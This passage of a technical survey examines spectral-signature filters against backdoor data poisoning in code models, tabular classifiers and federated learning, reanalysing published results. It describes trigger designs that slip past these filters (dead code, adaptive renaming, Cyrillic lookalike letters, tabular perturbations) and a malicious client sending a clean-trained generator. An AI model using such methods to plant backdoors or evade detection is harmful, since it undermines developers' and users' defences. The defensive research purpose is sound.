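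Yang and colleagues also restrict their main comparison to attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this excludes three of the four clean-label attacks. Like the 90% threshold of 2018, the rule leaves out weakly learned backdoors.

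## Tests on source code, tables and federated training

Algorithm 1 scores each class separately, but a model that reads a program and writes text about it has no classes. It outputs names or sentences, and most training examples have a unique output. The defender therefore has to score the whole training set at once, which makes the poisons a smaller share of the data being compared. If a defender scored all of CIFAR-10 together, the 500 marked cars would make up 1% of the examples instead of 9.1%, and the differences between frogs, trucks and ships would add to the variance that the trigger has to exceed. Poison rates in the code tests below are shares of the whole training set.

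The defender must also choose a representation for each example. Many of these models have an encoder, which turns the program into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output one word at a time. For each word, an attention mechanism gives the decoder a context vector, a weighted mix of the encoder's results for different parts of the program. A program therefore has one encoder output but a separate context vector for each word the decoder writes.

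### Scoring with several singular vectors

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the filter to models that predict the name of a method, a named block of code, from its contents. They trained the models on about 490,000 Java methods and 408,000 Python methods. Their triggers were dead code, which never runs, so it leaves the program's behavior unchanged. A fixed trigger was the same line every time, while a grammatical trigger was a line generated at random from a small set of rules. The attacker's target output was either static (always the name "create entry") or dynamic (the correct name with "new" in front).

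They replaced v with the top k singular vectors and gave each example the score

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖,

where the rows of V are the k vectors. The score is the length of the centered representation after projection onto those k directions. With k = 1, it ranks examples exactly as the 2018 score does. With k equal to the number of dimensions, it is simply the distance from the mean.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi reasoned that a change to a program's structure, unlike a change to a single pixel, can show up in many directions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also warns that backdoor signals in code may not concentrate along one direction.

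Using several vectors can also help when the trigger has one direction but the data's ordinary variation is larger along another. In the stretched version of the ten-point example, v was horizontal and both poisons scored zero. With k = 2, each poison scores 4.8 and no clean point scores more than 4.2, so the filter removes both poisons. But each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to the clean points' scores, so a larger k is not always better. In the 2020 tests, raising k from 1 often greatly increased the share of poisons caught, though the share did not rise steadily with k. The researchers settled on k = 10.

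The table shows results for two models on Java, with k = 10 and a share of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poison rate removed. One model is a recurrent network, which takes the program as a sequence of words and symbols. The other, code2seq, takes paths through the program's syntax tree. Each cell gives the share of poisons caught, then attack success after retraining.

| Model | Attack | Poison rate | Using the encoder output | Using context vectors |
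|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Static target, fixed trigger | 1% | 99.6%, 0% | 0%, 99.9% |
| Recurrent | Static target, grammatical trigger | 1% | 3.9%, about 98% | 0%, 98.0% |
| Recurrent | Static target, grammatical trigger | 5% | 99.9%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| code2seq | Static target, fixed trigger | 5% | 17.6%, 97.8% | 96.9%, 2.2% |
| code2seq | Static target, grammatical trigger | 5% | 6.0%, 97.9% | 96.0%, 31.6% |
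| code2seq | Dynamic target, fixed trigger | 10% | 31.9%, 65.3% | 97.7%, 20.3% |
| code2seq | Dynamic target, grammatical trigger | 10% | 27.1%, 61.2% | 97.6%, 0.1% |

For the recurrent network, the encoder output usually worked better than the context vectors, and on Python it caught at least 99.8% of the poisons in all eight attacks. For code2seq, whose encoder output is a plain average over paths, the context vectors worked far better. In one code2seq attack, filtering on the encoder output removed 7.5% of the data but caught 6.0% of the poisons, slightly worse than removing examples at random.

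A defender cannot check the share caught, and the wrong choice of representation can leave the attack fully intact.

Filtering had little effect on how well most of the retrained models predicted names, as measured by F1 score. The exception was Python with dynamic targets at a 10% poison rate, where F1 was between 23.4 and 24.9, compared with 26.7 for a model trained on clean data.

### A search over 252 combinations

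These models are now old, and later studies of attacks on code models mostly kept k = 10 and removed a share of the training examples equal to 1.5 times the poison rate. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether these settings suit newer models. They tested CodeBERT and CodeT5, two transformers pretrained on code, on describing Python functions in words. The attacker's target output was always the sentence "This function is load from the disk safely."

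The source code tests used fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers, each at three poison rates. Adaptive triggers rename parts of the program based on the surrounding code, so the trigger can differ in every poisoned sample. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

Le and colleagues tested the defense with seven values of k between 1 and 50, representations from either model, and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. That makes 28 settings for each of the nine scenarios, or 252 combinations. The experiments took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors, an average of five hours per combination.

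| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success after filtering, usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that another setting beat the usual one in six of the nine scenarios, by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their published figures show lower attack success in only five. The sixth is presumably the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both settings stopped the attack and only the quality of the descriptions differed. The average of 41.67 points matches the sum of the five reductions divided by six, whereas the average over those five scenarios would be 50 points.

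The best settings are an upper limit on what a defender could achieve, because the researchers chose them after measuring attack success with the attacker's trigger. A defender does not have the trigger and so cannot tell which of the 28 retrained models is safe. Picking the lowest of 28 results also favors those that were low by chance, especially if the tests were small. The unrounded figures for the fixed trigger at 5%, 28.07% and 98.25%, match 16 and 56 out of 57, so that comparison may rest on a few dozen triggered examples.

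The amount of data removed may also explain part of the gain. At a poison rate of 5%, the usual setting may have removed 7.5% of the data (1.5 times the poison rate), while the search for the best setting tried only 10% and 15%. At a poison rate of 10%, both settings could remove 15%, so the gains there must come from k, the representation or chance.

Across all settings, the effect of k depended strongly on the poison rate. The table gives average attack success after filtering, with 95% confidence intervals.

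| Poison rate | k below 10 | k of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

Ordinary variation among programs may fill the top few directions and push the trigger's direction further down the list, which would explain the large difference at 1%. At 5% and 10%, a small k did slightly better, but the intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that a small k is better at those rates.

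The removal budget may explain why a filter with a large k did so much better at the lowest poison rate than at the higher ones. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes 10% catches every poisoned example that ranks in the top tenth. When 10% is poisoned, the same filter catches them all only if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, so even a good ranking leaves many behind.

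The results again depend on the representation. With the fixed trigger at 10%, the lowest attack success after filtering was 42.1%, using CodeBERT's representation, while with CodeT5's it stayed at 100%. To see why the filter misses some adaptive poisons, Le and colleagues compared them with those it caught. The missed poisons were longer on average with CodeBERT and shorter with CodeT5. This suggests that the scores partly reflect a program's length and complexity instead of its trigger.

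Every poisoned example here has the same output sentence, so a defender could also find the attack by counting repeated outputs. A sentence attached to 1% of a training set would stand out in that count, with no need to compute singular vectors. Attacks with dynamic targets would be harder to find this way, but Le and colleagues did not test them.

### The share caught and the purity of what remains

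Retraining a model for each setting takes a lot of computation, so many studies report only recall, the share of poisons that the filter catches. Le and colleagues checked whether recall predicts attack success after retraining. They ranked the settings by each measure and computed Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Recall had a correlation of only 0.31 with the defense's success. Purity, the share of the remaining data that is clean, had a correlation of 0.76.

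Purity does better because the retrained model learns from the poisons that remain, and recall does not say how many that is. If a share p of the training set is poisoned and the filter removes a share q of all examples with recall r, the poisoned share of what remains is

p(1 − r)/(1 − q).

If a filter removes 15% of a 100,000-example training set and catches 95% of the poisoned examples, it leaves 50 of them at a poison rate of 1% and 500 at a rate of 10%. Recall is the same, but at the higher rate the model trains on ten times as many poisoned examples.

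This reasoning explains why recall does badly when the comparison mixes poison rates. At a single rate, the formula implies that recall and purity should rank settings almost alike, since q takes only two similar values. They did at 1%, where the correlations were 0.86 for recall and 0.87 for purity. But the reported correlations were −0.05 and 0.57 at 5%, and 0.01 and 0.57 at 10%. The gap could arise if many settings caught few poisons, because removing more data at random raises recall without making the remaining data purer. Le and colleagues do not explain it.

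Purity is also a poor way to compare attacks. At a 5% poison rate, the best settings left the dataset 99.83% clean for the fixed trigger and 99.67% clean for the adaptive one. The fixed trigger still succeeded 28% of the time despite having fewer poisons left, while the adaptive one never succeeded. The model evidently needs fewer examples to learn a trigger that never changes.

In the last two code2seq attacks in the 2020 results table, the filter left roughly 1,250 and 1,300 of about 54,400 poisons. Recall and purity were nearly the same for both attacks, so neither measure predicts the difference in attack success, which was 20.3% in one and 0.1% in the other.

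A defender cannot compute recall or purity, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers can use them to compare filters without retraining every time. Le and colleagues suggest that a defender could still estimate whether the poison rate is high and choose k accordingly. They found that at a poison rate of 10%, CodeBERT's BLEU score, a measure of how closely its descriptions match reference ones, rose from 17.7 to about 26. This estimate works only if the test data are poisoned too, so that the attacker's sentence counts as the right answer. On clean test data, the score changed by less than 10%.

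### Fine-tuned language models

Le and colleagues checked their findings on a more recent model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a language model for code. They tested only the 1% poison rate and compared k = 10 with k = 50, again using knowledge of the attack to choose the larger value.

| Trigger | Attack success, k = 10 | Attack success, k = 50 | Clean share of remaining data, k = 10 and k = 50 |
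|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% | 99.9555%, 99.9557% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 50% | 99.9568%, 99.9568% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 99.9076%, 99.9176% |

They describe the improvement as significant, but the purity figures make this doubtful. For the grammatical trigger, the data left after filtering were equally clean to four decimal places, so a better filter can hardly explain why attack success halved. All six success rates are also multiples of one eighth, so the test may have used as few as eight triggered examples. In that case, the fall from 25% to 12.5% could be due to a single example.

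With the fixed trigger and k = 10, less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, so the filter had caught more than 90% of the poisons, but the backdoor still worked every time. A high detection rate was not enough to stop a trigger this easy to learn. Souly and colleagues similarly found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

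*GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for language models. It argues that earlier filters, including spectral signatures, depend on having enough data and do worse when poisons are greatly outnumbered, because they compare examples with one another in a shared representation space. For each example, *GradSentry* instead computes the gradient of the model's output layer, which describes how that example would change the layer's weights. It then measures how evenly the gradient's largest singular values are spread and flags examples with an unusually even spread as poisoned. These singular values describe one example's effect on the model, while those in spectral signatures describe variation across a whole class.

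In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor in a code model so that its owner can later prove that someone copied it. Their method spreads the trigger over several places in the text and swaps single letters for lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". They report low detection rates for spectral signatures. A search for identifiers that mix alphabets would probably find these letters without access to the model.

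### Tabular data

Tables of customer or patient records raise another difficulty because they mix numbers with categories such as occupation. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents an attack for such data. The attack converts each category to a number based on how common it is, then uses a trained model to find a small change that pushes rows toward the target class. A penalty keeps the changed rows close to the most common values in the table. The attack then converts the numbers back to categories and gives the poisoned rows the target label.

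This design hinders a spectral filter, because rows that already resemble the target class are likely to have representations near that class's center. With 2% of all rows poisoned, the attack succeeded on 88% to 100% of triggered rows across five datasets and four models.

Tajalli and colleagues tested the 2018 filter at this poison rate and gave it the true rate. They used the strongest version of their trigger, which they considered the least favorable condition for the attacker. The filter failed in more than 75% of cases, or over 78% according to the paper's introduction. The paper has no table of these results, so it is unclear how many poisoned records the filter had to miss for a case to count as a failure. The filter did best on the smallest dataset, which has about 11,000 bank marketing records. It detected simpler triggers from earlier work more easily.

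When 2% of all rows are poisoned, the poisoned share of the target class depends on the size of that class. The published class sizes imply a share of about 4% in three of the datasets and about 8% in the census data. In the credit card data, only 0.2% of the rows are real frauds, so if the attacker relabels another 2% as fraud, about 91% of the fraud class is poisoned.

The squared score cannot work there, because the class mean lies close to the poisons and the real frauds look like the outliers. A developer could notice this attack without a spectral method, since the number of frauds would have grown elevenfold.

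The removal rule may account for some of the other failures. Tajalli and colleagues describe it as removing 1.5 times the poison rate. If their program removed 3% of each class, it would leave at least a quarter of the poisons in a class that was 4% poisoned, even with a perfect ranking. If it removed 1.5 times the number of poisons in each class, as Algorithm 1 does, the failures must come from the ranking.

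### Federated training

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only the updated model to a central server. The server never receives the training examples, so it cannot filter them. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) moves the scoring to the clients. Each client scores its own examples class by class, runs activation clustering, and combines the examples that either method flags.

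Each client keeps the flagged examples and uses them to train a small generator, a network that produces similar-looking images. It sends the generator to the server along with its model. The server averages the generators and, after training ends, uses the average to produce 1,000 synthetic images. It then trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all classes on these images while still classifying 500 clean images correctly.

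The score is the signed distance along v, whereas the 2018 score squares that distance. A client flags an example only if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. Because the sign of v is arbitrary, the poisons can fall below the average, where the client won't flag them. In the original ten-point example, the threshold is 3.72, so the client flags the poisons at 4.8, but it flags nothing if the software returns v with the opposite sign. Applying the threshold on both sides of the average would fix this.

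Wehbi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs with 100 clients. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each of these poisoned 30% of its data with patch triggers. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.4% without a defense to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%.

These poison rates are a problem for a filter that works class by class. A client has 500 CIFAR-10 images on average, so a malicious client makes 150 poisons. If they all carry the same label and the client has about 50 real images of that class, about three quarters of the class is poisoned. Both detection methods would then tend to flag the real images, because clustering flags the smaller group and the class mean lies nearer the poisons. Honest clients also flag clean images, since clustering returns a smaller group in every class.

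Wehbi and colleagues switched off each detection method in turn on CIFAR-10, though they do not report how many poisons the clients flagged. The averages below cover nine combinations of attack type and share of malicious clients.

| Detection used | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score and clustering | 77.9% | 4.0% |
| Spectral score only | 77.0% | 5.3% |
| Clustering only | 70.7% | 5.8% |

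Adding the spectral score to clustering lowered attack success by less than two percentage points and raised clean accuracy by about seven, although the paper's text and table disagree on some of the accuracy figures. All three versions stopped most of the attacks, so much of the protection may come from the final training step on the server. Training the generators on randomly chosen images would have shown how much the detection contributes.

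The method also relies on malicious clients to run the detection and train their generators as instructed. Wehbi and colleagues assume that these clients comply to avoid being excluded from the federation. An attacker who controls a client's software as well as its data could instead send the server a generator trained only on clean images.
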